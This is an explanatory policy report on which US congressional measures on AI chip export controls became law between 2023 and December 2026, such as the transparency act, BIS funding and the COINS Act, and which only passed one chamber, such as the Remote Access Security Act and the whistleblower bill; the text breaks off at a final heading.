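# AI Chip Export Measures in Congress, 2023–2026: What Became Law and What Only Advanced

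## How a chip export measure becomes law, and how the measures are counted

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on which foreign buyers may obtain the specialized processors that train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the U.S. controls. They mainly target China, and the company they affect most is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced dozens of measures to tighten the controls or write them into statute. Some cover the machines that make chips, and others cover renting chips over the internet.

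As of 7 December 2026, very little of the AI chip export legislation in Congress has become law. The clearest example is the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which the president signed into law on 19 August 2025. It requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on export license applications but does not block any sales. No statute bars the sale of a particular AI chip to China.

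Three stronger bills are pending as parts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott endorsed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass them in remarks his office released on 6 December, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A separate bill on remote access to chips has passed the House but is not law. The measures that the previous Congress left unfinished have expired. Last year's attempt to add the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, to the defense bill also failed.

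### Who controls chip exports now

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, but Congress has handed much of the work on exports to the executive branch. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the history. Congress built the first comprehensive peacetime system in 1949 and for decades gave its export laws expiry dates. The 1979 statute lapsed for the last time in 2001, and presidents then kept the controls running for years by declaring a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of a defense authorization act, ended that arrangement and has no expiry date.

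ECRA has no expiry date, so there is no renewal at which members of Congress can bargain over its terms. A member who wants a different chip policy has to find a bill to carry it and the votes to pass it.

ECRA gives the president broad power over exports. Under section 4812 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president "shall control" the export of items under US jurisdiction, through means such as regulations and lists of controlled items. The section does not name any chip or set a performance threshold. The U.S. Code leaves the list of controlled items to the Secretary of Commerce, and BIS does the daily work of defining classes of goods by their technical characteristics and requiring licenses to ship them to certain destinations. Exporters apply for these licenses, and the government approves or refuses each application.

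BIS used this power in October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has since revised the rules. Because the rules are regulations, a president can loosen them without Congress, either by having BIS rewrite them or by having it grant licenses under the existing ones. Policy can change quickly. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a processor Nvidia designed to fit within the US limits for China, and three months later it reversed itself (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December 2025 it moved to license the more powerful H200 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025).

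The same power can also tighten controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule that was a first step toward denying Chinese companies access to chip clusters fit for training advanced models, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), an article in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. Congress did not vote on any of these changes.

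This explains why some bills seem to do nothing new. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would, among other things, ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026) described this as writing the existing controls into law. Enactment would not immediately change shipments of Blackwell chips, but the president would lose the power to permit them while the ban lasted.

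### From introduction to entry into force

Any member can introduce a bill without anyone else's agreement. The chamber then refers it to a committee, which for export controls is Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs in the Senate. A chip bill therefore needs the support of a Senate chairman whose committee deals mainly with banking and housing.

Most bills stop in committee. If the committee takes one up, members debate it, amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Here, "reported" means that a bill has passed that vote, though it still has no legal force. The committee stage can be quick. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of House Foreign Affairs, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the Blackwell ban, on 19 December 2025, and his committee approved it on 21 January 2026.

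The House can pass a bill by the ordinary route, which takes a simple majority, or under "suspension of the rules", a shortcut that leaders use for measures with wide support. Under suspension, debate lasts forty minutes, members cannot offer floor amendments, and passage takes two-thirds of those voting, or 290 votes if all 435 members vote. A bill that fails under suspension can return by the ordinary route.

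The Senate has a shortcut that is faster but easier to block. Under unanimous consent, a senator asks the chamber to pass a bill, and it passes if nobody objects. If anyone objects, the sponsors need floor time, which is scarce, and usually the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A large majority in the House is therefore a poor guide to a bill's chances in the Senate.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreign customers' use of American chips over a network. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, but it has not become law. The law firm Baker McKenzie judged at the time of the House vote that the bill was probably not important enough politically to get ordinary Senate floor time, but that it might pass the Senate by unanimous consent because it had bipartisan support.

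Both chambers must then approve identical text. The simplest way is for the second chamber to pass the first chamber's bill unchanged, as the Senate did with the 2025 transparency act. The legislative history printed at the end of the act lists House passage on 5 May and Senate passage on 22 July, but no committee report. Anyone who tracked chip legislation through filed committee reports would therefore have missed a bill that became law.

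Larger bills take a longer path. For the defense bill, each chamber prepares its own version, negotiators settle on one text, and both chambers hold a final vote on it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the full House had passed its version, while the Senate text was still that of the Armed Services Committee. A provision can enter or leave the bill at several points, including through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's floor leaders negotiate and add in one step.

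Provisions are dropped from bills often enough to need a category of their own. On 9 October 2025 the Senate passed legislation that included the GAIN AI Act, a provision giving US companies priority access to advanced chips. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the vote a setback for the industry. Eight weeks later lawmakers had kept the provision out of the defense bill, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported a victory for Nvidia.

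A bill that passes both chambers goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return, in which case it dies. The president cannot strike out a single provision. The annual defense bill appeals to sponsors of chip measures largely because a president who dislikes their text has to accept it or veto the entire bill.

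A measure can become law well before it has practical effect. The transparency act became binding when the president signed it, but the Commerce Department had a year to deliver the first report and must report only if Congress provides the money. The gap would be wider under the Remote Access Security Act, because its definition of remote access applies only where the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Cloud companies would have no new duties under the act until the department acted.

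All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. Bills carry over from the first year to the second, as the AI Overwatch Act did, but every unfinished bill expires at the end of the second year. To revive one, a sponsor must reintroduce the text under a new number and start over, regardless of any votes it had already won. The 118th Congress covered 2023 and 2024. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, so the pending chip measures have less than four weeks left.

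### How the measures are counted

One proposal can make news at many stages, so there will be many more news reports than proposals. This report uses three rules to avoid confusing the two.

Each measure counts once per Congress, at the furthest stage it reached. A bill that clears committee and then passes the House counts once, as having passed one chamber. If the sponsor reintroduces the same text in the next Congress, it counts again, because votes from the previous Congress don't carry over.

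Second, companion bills count as one measure. They have the same or nearly the same text and are introduced in both the House and the Senate so that the two chambers can work on them at once.

Third, a measure whose text is added to a larger bill is still counted as its own measure. If the larger bill becomes law with the text in it, the measure counts as enacted. If negotiators remove the text, the measure counts as inserted and stripped, even if one chamber had already passed the larger bill with the text in it, because that chamber voted on the whole package. While the larger bill is pending, the measure keeps the stage it reached on its own.

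To illustrate the difference, suppose a representative and a senator each introduce the same short bill, a hypothetical "Chip Registry Act" that would require exporters to record the location of every AI chip they sell abroad.

| Month | Event | "Advances" in a careless count | Status under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Both members introduce the text | 0 | One measure, introduced |
| April | House Foreign Affairs approves the House bill | 1 | Reported |
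| June | Senate Banking approves the Senate bill | 2 | Reported |
| September | The House passes its defense bill with the text inside | 3 | Reported, and carried in a larger bill |
| October | The Senate manager's amendment includes the text | 4 | Reported, and carried in a larger bill |
| December | Negotiators leave the text out of the final defense bill | 4 | Inserted and stripped |

The careless count ends the year at four advances and omits the December loss. Exporters have the same legal duties as they did in January.

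Something similar has happened with real bills. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of three chip bills by mid-July 2026, and the Senate manager's amendment was going to include all three. Scott's endorsement in December was also reported. Each bill therefore had three reports of progress, none of which was of the bill becoming law.

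### What counts as a chip export measure

A chip export measure is a bill or provision that controls foreign access to AI chips, chipmaking equipment or computing power, or that directs how the government controls that access. Some subjects are borderline cases under this definition.

The count includes measures on chipmaking equipment, because a country that can buy the machines can eventually make the chips, and BIS has treated the two together since October 2022. It also includes measures on cloud access, because a company that rents chips in a foreign data center gets the computing power without importing anything. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS has not historically regulated such access broadly, which leaves a gap that Congress could fill.

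The count excludes measures on American investment in China. The Treasury Department runs the rules on such investment, which govern the flow of money to Chinese firms, not who may obtain a chip. This exclusion lowers the tally of enacted measures, since Congress wrote limits on such investment into the defense act for fiscal 2026. The count also excludes measures on AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that make up the finished system. Someone who obtains the weights has the product of the computing but still needs chips to run the model. A bill that covers both weights and chips counts for its chip provisions.

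General export control bills are the hardest to classify. The transparency act does not mention chips. It covers license applications for all controlled goods going to companies that are on either of two US restriction lists and are located in arms-embargoed countries, including China. This report counts it as a chip export measure because it covers chip licenses for those companies and directs how the Commerce Department must account for its decisions. If the report counted only bills that name chips or computing power, the act would not be on the short list of measures that became law.

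## Measures that became law

Between 2023 and early December 2026, Congress enacted at least five laws related to AI chip exports. One requires the Commerce Department to report on export licenses, three fund BIS, and one restricts American investment in foreign technology companies. None of them bars a company from exporting any chip.

The table sorts these measures into four kinds. Reporting laws require the government to give Congress information, and funding laws pay for the agency that runs the controls. Adjacent restrictions limit other dealings with the same foreign industries, such as investment. Direct limits on chip exports forbid certain sales or set conditions that exporters must meet.

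| Kind of law | Enacted, 2023 to early December 2026 | Number | Who has to act | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Transparency act (Public Law 119-34) | 1 | Secretary of Commerce | First report due by 19 August 2026 |
| Funding | Spending laws for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 3 | BIS, which spends the money | On signature of each law |
| Adjacent restriction | Investment rules in the fiscal 2026 defense act | 1 | Treasury first, then American investors | New Treasury rules due by March 2027 |
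| Direct limit on chip exports | None | 0 | Nobody | Not applicable |

Only the transparency act meets the definition of a chip export measure. The spending laws fund BIS's work but don't direct which chips it controls, and the investment rules apply to money rather than exports.

### The annual report on export licenses

Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, introduced the transparency act on 13 February 2025. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Bill Requiring Commerce to Report Export License Application Information to Congress Proceeds* links the act to a perception in Congress that BIS had approved many licenses for restricted companies in China despite a policy of generally refusing them.

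The bill met no recorded opposition. According to Congress.wiki, an unofficial bill tracker, the House passed an amended text by voice vote under suspension of the rules, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent. Congress Docket, another tracker, shows that the Senate discharged its Banking Committee from the bill on the day the Senate passed it. The bill reached the president on 15 August, and he signed it four days later. Neither chamber took a roll-call vote, so the record does not show which members would support a stricter measure.

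The act places its duty on the Secretary of Commerce, who must report every year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. For each license application or other request for authorization, the text that the U.S. Congress enacted requires:

- the applicant's name
- a brief description of the item, including its export control code (advanced AI chips fall under 3A090)
- the end user's name and location
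- an estimate of the value
- the date of submission and the government's decision

The report must also include aggregate statistics on the applications and the date, location and result of any end-use checks, in which officials verify that a foreign buyer is using the goods as US rules allow. The secretary must leave out anything that could jeopardize a continuing investigation. The enacted text does not mention enforcement actions, though some summaries, including one by the trade lawyer Scott Wise, list them among the report's contents.

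The report covers only companies that are both in an embargoed country and on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, where BIS names foreign parties that face special license requirements. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Syria. A listed company in Singapore therefore falls outside the report, as does a Chinese company on neither list.

An earlier version seems to have been much broader. LexBlog's *Improving Export Control Transparency Act Introduced to Increase Transparency* (2025) describes the bill as it was first introduced in the Senate, when a company had to meet only one of three conditions: having a presence in an embargoed country, being on the Entity List, or being on the Military End-User List. That wording would have covered license applications for any buyer in China.

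The act imposes no new duties on exporters. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) calls it "only a reporting requirement" and notes that it changes neither the scope of the controls nor the policy for reviewing licenses. In January 2026, five months after the president signed the act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a regulation that moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The new policy covers only chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, and exporters must meet further conditions. The transparency act did not prevent this change, and it would not have prevented a stricter rule.

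The lawyers who wrote about the act in 2025 expected its effects to be indirect. The law firm Akin Gump thought the reports could lead to hearings, requests to companies, or pressure to revoke licenses. Morrison Foerster suggested that BIS might approve fewer licenses for listed companies because Congress would see each one. A lawyer interviewed in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) was more worried about leaks, which could damage an exporter's reputation before any court could act.

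BIS had to submit the first report by 19 August 2026. Neither the department nor either committee appears to have announced its delivery by early December. BIS may still have met the deadline, because everything in the report except the aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure, and BIS could have sent it to the committees without telling anyone else. BIS would have trouble citing a lack of appropriations as an excuse, since its budget rose that year.

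### What Congress learned without the new law

ECRA already requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to send Congress a general annual report, but the report gives little detail. The *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 reports 16 new licenses for Entity List companies from the second through the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. It does not itemize them. The transparency act requires an entry for each application.

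ECRA also entitles the chairman or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction to any licensing information on request. Akin Gump concludes that the 2025 act gave Congress no new access. The act did make some of the disclosure automatic, which matters most when BIS is slow to answer or nobody on the committee thinks to ask.

Members used the older power twice in 2026. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, demanded documents about a possible gap in the controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026). A January 2025 rule requires foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that advanced chips need an export license unless they carry out certain checks on the customer. Warren argued that this rule had lost its force when BIS stopped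 enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that supplied the worldwide license requirement on which the foundry rule relied. She argued that this left an opening like the one Huawei had used to order chips from Taiwan's TSMC through an intermediary.

The second use produced much more. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, published records of Nvidia's and AMD's license applications for China. His committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.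 These are permissions to ship, so fewer chips may have reached China.

The annual report might have left out most of this trade. The committee stressed that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but the transparency act refers only to the two BIS lists. The large chip licenses appear to have gone to unlisted buyers, because BIS says its 16 licenses for Entity List companies covered only unusual situations, such as closing operations in sanctioned countries. If so, the only chip export measure that Congress enacted does not cover the chip sales that most alarm its supporters.

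### Investment rules in the fiscal 2026 defense act

The outbound investment rules became law as part of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025. Title LXXXV of that act contains the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which is a revised version of an earlier bill, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). Supporters had also promoted the rules as the FIGHT China Act, and previous attempts to enact them had failed.

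The COINS Act builds on a program that the Biden administration created by executive order in 2023. The Treasury Department runs the program under regulations that took effect on 2 January 2025, according to Pillsbury's *Taking a Closer Look at the COINS Act*. The regulations apply to American investments in businesses linked to China that work on semiconductors, AI systems or quantum information technology. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the program prohibits some investments and requires investors to notify the government of others.

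The act imposed no new obligations on investors when the president signed it. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that it left the existing regulations unchanged and called for changes in later ones. Pillsbury says Treasury has 450 days to issue the new rules, which puts the deadline in mid-March 2027. They are to cover countries besides China and a wider range of technologies. Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* warns that Treasury's choices could narrow some parts of the program and expand others. As of early December 2026, the old rules remain in force, and the additions have been enacted but do not yet bind investors.

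The act now expressly authorizes the program, so abolishing it would take another law. Before the act, a president could have ended the original program by revoking the executive order.

An earlier export control law gives some reason to doubt that the rules will arrive by the deadline. In 2022 Congress gave the executive branch broader power to stop Americans from helping the intelligence and security agencies of countries such as China and Russia. BIS proposed regulations in 2024, but in an August 2026 letter, Sen. Ron Wyden's office (2026) was still urging the Commerce Secretary to finish them.

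The investment rules can reasonably be treated as a chip export measure, because American money can help a Chinese company design or manufacture the chips that export controls keep it from buying. Blocking the chips while allowing the money would partly undermine the controls. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, defended the rules on national security grounds. Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk research company, quotes him as saying that Americans' savings had helped "build up China's military and economy".

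Treasury's investment rules and BIS's export rules can lead to opposite results for the same Chinese AI company. Treasury's rules determine whether an American venture fund may buy shares in the company, while BIS's rules determine whether Nvidia may sell it processors. Congress also kept the two sets of rules under separate statutes. The COINS Act amends the Defense Production Act of 1950, while BIS works under ECRA. Counting the investment rules would raise the number of enacted chip export measures from one to two, even though they do not limit the sale of any chip.

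### Money for BIS

Congress can also affect chip exports through its funding for the BIS staff who review licenses and investigate smuggling. BIS gets its money through the annual spending law for commerce, justice and science agencies. It received $191 million for fiscal 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). For fiscal 2025, Congress relied on a full-year continuing resolution, a law that keeps agencies running largely on existing terms (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*), and the bureau's budget stayed at $191 million.

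The administration then asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, a 59 percent increase, the largest in the bureau's history. Almost all of the extra money, $106 million, was for enforcement. It would have paid for 226 more positions and more than doubled the number of export control officers abroad. The bureau justified the request partly by its caseload, which averaged 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. Another $6 million was for 19 positions, including specialized engineers.

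House appropriators proposed giving BIS the full $303 million it requested, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate committee approved $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), which the president signed on 23 January 2026, provides $235 million. That is $44 million more than the year before, or about two fifths of the increase the administration wanted. BIS may keep $94 million of the total until it is spent, whereas most agency money expires.

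The paragraph that funds BIS reserves no money specifically for chips. It funds "export administration and national security activities" in general. By contrast, the preceding paragraph, on the International Trade Administration, reserves at least $16.4 million for enforcing trade duties against China. The explanatory statement accompanying the law also guides how agencies allocate their funds, and it could contain more specific direction on chips. The House Appropriations Committee described the purpose of the $235 million for BIS as combating the illicit export of dual-use technologies, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses.

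Two enforcement cases show why the larger budget matters. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, for exports to a company on the Entity List. In March federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The larger budget probably contributed little to either case, since it became law only weeks before.

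Complaints about BIS's performance also continued after its funding increased. In July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted a letter accusing the bureau's leadership of letting license reviews slow "to a trickle" after the Commerce Department lost about a fifth of its staff. BIS reports that it took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, close to the 60 days in 2024. Both accounts may be accurate, because the bureau's figure does not cover 2026.

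### Testing the claim that Congress enacted no direct limit

The licenses that Mast published are good evidence that no statute bans advanced chip sales to China. BIS approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips like the H200 to Chinese companies. It can change its own regulations, but it could not have approved these sales if Congress had prohibited them, unless the law allowed BIS to waive the ban.

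The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also limited chip exports directly. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips going to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion, with an exception for American companies that report on their shipments. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, also an agency rule, adopted under an earlier administration.

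ECRA makes it a crime to break BIS's rules, and the defendants in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years in prison. But the law predates 2023 and lets the executive branch choose which chips to restrict. The backers of the three chip bills pending for the fiscal 2027 defense bill want a statute that would take away part of that choice.

The total of five laws is a minimum. Kharon describes the fiscal 2026 defense act as strengthening export control authorities alongside the investment rules. The defense acts for fiscal 2024 and 2025 and the emergency spending law of April 2024 are also long enough to contain smaller provisions on the subject. One of these laws could easily contain another reporting requirement that drew little public notice, but not an outright ban on exporting advanced chips to China, because BIS would have had to comply with such a ban when it eased the H200 rules in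 January 2026.

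## Measures that passed one chamber

Two chip export proposals have passed one chamber as standalone bills but have not become law. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House in September 2024 and again in January 2026, so it is listed once for each Congress. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations, passed the Senate in May 2026.

A vote in one chamber has no legal effect, but it shows that the chamber's leaders were willing to schedule the bill and that a majority accepted a particular text. The other chamber has no deadline for taking up the bill and can let it expire without a vote.

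### The gap in export law

ECRA lets BIS control exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Renting computing power involves none of these. A Chinese company can lease chips in a Malaysian data center, send its training data over the internet and receive a finished model without the chips leaving the building. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, summed up the supporters' view as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it" in the House debate, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

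The bill's supporters and the lawyers who have analyzed it disagree about how wide the gap in current rules is. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (FDD Action, 2026) maintains that BIS has no authority to require a license when a foreign customer trains an AI model on controlled chips remotely. Baker McKenzie describes a narrower gap. In 2025 BIS warned companies that giving customers access to advanced chips for AI training could require a license if the work might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The warning relied on BIS's "catch-all" controls, which apply to dangerous end uses even when no other license requirement does. Baker McKenzie's account is probably more accurate, but even under that account most ordinary commercial rental falls outside the rules.

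According to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), Chinese AI companies were trying in November 2026 to rent Nvidia computing capacity outside China because they feared that Washington would soon restrict it. The rule BIS adopted that month limits some of this trade, but it controls shipments of the chips, not their use over a network.

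### What the bill would let Commerce do

The 2026 text adds remote access to the activities that ECRA directs the president to control. Access counts as "remote access" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- a foreign person gets access through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud computing service
- that person is somewhere other than where the item is
- the item is under US export jurisdiction
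- the access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy

The last condition leaves the scope of the controls to the secretary, who could make the determination for one model of chip, a whole class of chips or none. The bill names no chip or country and sets no date for a decision. Baker McKenzie infers that some cloud services might therefore remain unregulated.

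If the bill became law while the Chinese company in the Malaysian example was still renting its chips, the lease would continue as before. Before BIS could restrict it, the secretary would have to find that this use posed a serious risk, and BIS would have to write a regulation. The department would also have to inform House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking of the risk, how the regulation addressed it and the likely effect on the US economy. The committees could object, but under the bill Commerce would not need their approval. Once the regulation took effect, BIS could require a license for the lease, and it could grant one. The obligation could fall on the cloud provider as well as the customer, because the bill extends several parts of ECRA to the provision of remote access.

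Some members described a stronger bill than the one the House passed. Representative Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who wrote the bill, told the House in 2024 that it would prohibit all exports of chips, including through the cloud, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024). Neither version prohibits anything until the executive branch acts. In 2026 Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that the bill "demands that the administration act". It firmly requires only that Commerce keep two committees informed about planned regulations.

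Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but the House text covered any foreign person. Baumgartner may have been describing an earlier draft, since FDD Action's endorsement refers to people from the same four countries. Under the House text, a secretary could use the power against customers in friendly countries or decline to use it against Chinese ones.

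The bill's scope also changed between the two Congresses. The 2024 version covered only goods on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive items, and left the president to decide which of them warranted control. One example it gave of a serious risk was training an AI model that could make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. Others were the use of quantum computers for cyberattacks and access to hacking tools. The 2026 version drops the examples and the limit to listed goods, so it covers more items and gives Commerce less guidance about when to act.

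### Two House votes and no Senate vote

Lawler introduced the first version in April 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by unanimous consent on 16 May, according to the legislative tracker Open States. Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) recounts that Speaker Mike Johnson included it in a package of China bills. The House passed it by voice vote on 9 September. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8152* (2024) records that the Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee. Congress Docket lists no later action, so the bill expired with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025.

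Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. The committee approved it 51–0 two days later, and the House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026, with 39 members not voting (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate again referred it to the Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill, S. 3519. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, leads the companion bill with Democrat Ron Wyden, and one more senator from each party is an original cosponsor.

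| | 118th Congress | 119th Congress |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | H.R. 8152 | H.R. 2683 |
| Introduced | 29 April 2024 | 7 April 2025 |
| House committee | Unanimous consent, 16 May 2024 | 51–0, 9 April 2025 |
| House floor | Voice vote, 9 September 2024 | 369–22, 12 January 2026 |
| Senate | Referred to Banking | Referred to Banking |
| Time from House passage to the end of the Congress | 116 days | 356 days |
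| Outcome | Expired | Pending on 7 December 2026 |

The committee approved the bill without dissent both times, and the House passed it by at least two-thirds both times, so its two entries are not evidence of growing support. The second House vote mainly added a record of where each member stood. Even the Senate companion may not have been new, since Akin noted similar legislation in the Senate in 2024.

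The Senate had less than four months to consider the first bill, in an election year, so lack of time could explain why it did not act. It has now had the second bill for almost eleven months, which makes that explanation less likely. Baker McKenzie thought in January that the second bill could pass by unanimous consent, but it has not. A senator may have objected privately, or the sponsors may have preferred to wait for a larger bill, but the bill's published history does not show the reason.

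House members have also tried a milder approach. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, according to the IANS news agency report *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Moolenaar was an original cosponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, so the new bill suggests he did not expect the Senate to close the cloud loophole soon.

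The bill gained new attention in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Lawmakers from both parties then called for tighter controls and pressed Congress to pass at least four chip bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, The Korea Times reported. Some language on remote access may still reach the president in the defense package even if H.R. 2683 does not. If both fail, supporters will have to start a third time under new leadership, since control of Congress changes hands in January (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

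### The Senate's whistleblower bill

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act passed the Senate and went to the House. It would pay people who help the government catch violations of existing export rules, without restricting any additional exports. The program would cover every kind of controlled good, but the bill's findings single out the diversion of leading-edge AI chips to adversary countries. It counts as a chip export measure because it directs how Commerce enforces the chip controls.

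The text that the Senate passed, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), sets up a process with three main steps:

1. Within 120 days of enactment, Commerce creates the reward program and a secure website for reports. People can also report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though the secretary may require their names before paying them.
2. Commerce has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. If it is, the department must open a formal investigation, and it must generally update the whistleblower at least every 90 days.
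3. If the information leads to a fine, the secretary may pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

A whistleblower whose information led to a fine as large as the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials could receive between $25.2 million and $75.6 million. But the secretary would not have to pay an award. Any award would be a percentage of the money the government actually collects, so a fine that a shell company never pays would earn the whistleblower nothing. The program is also meant to reward information that leads to the forfeiture of property, such as smuggled servers, but the bill's award rules mention only fines, which may be a drafting oversight.

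To qualify, a whistleblower must volunteer information that Commerce does not already have and submit it under penalty of perjury. Foreign citizens are eligible, which is useful because smuggling often runs through companies abroad. People on the Entity List or two other restriction lists are ineligible, as are federal employees acting within their duties. Compliance staff, internal auditors and some company directors generally cannot collect an award for what they learn in those jobs. Exceptions include people who reported the problem inside the company at least 120 days earlier, which gives the company time to respond before they have a financial reason to go to the government.

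The bill would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation. An employer could not fire, demote, threaten or harass someone for lawfully reporting a violation to the company, to law enforcement or to Commerce. An employee who proved retaliation in federal court would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The protection would not cover people who knowingly report false information.

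Fines from cases that begin with or depend on whistleblower information would go into a new Treasury fund to pay for awards and for running the program. Once Commerce had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the money on export enforcement more generally. Until the first fines came in, BIS would have to cover the costs from its existing budget. That could strain the bureau, because its agents already carry heavy caseloads and every report would come with a 60-day deadline.

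Senator John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, brought the bill to the floor on 20 May 2026. The Senate discharged the Banking Committee, replaced the original text with a version from Senator Mike Rounds and passed the bill, all by unanimous consent. The committee therefore never reported the bill, and there was no roll-call vote.

The House received the bill on 21 May and held it at the desk, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. This lets House leaders bring the bill directly to the floor without sending it to a committee, but they do not appear to have done so by early December. The House companion, H.R. 6322, is also waiting for a floor vote. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–1 on 22 April, according to Congress Docket.

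### What a lopsided vote is worth

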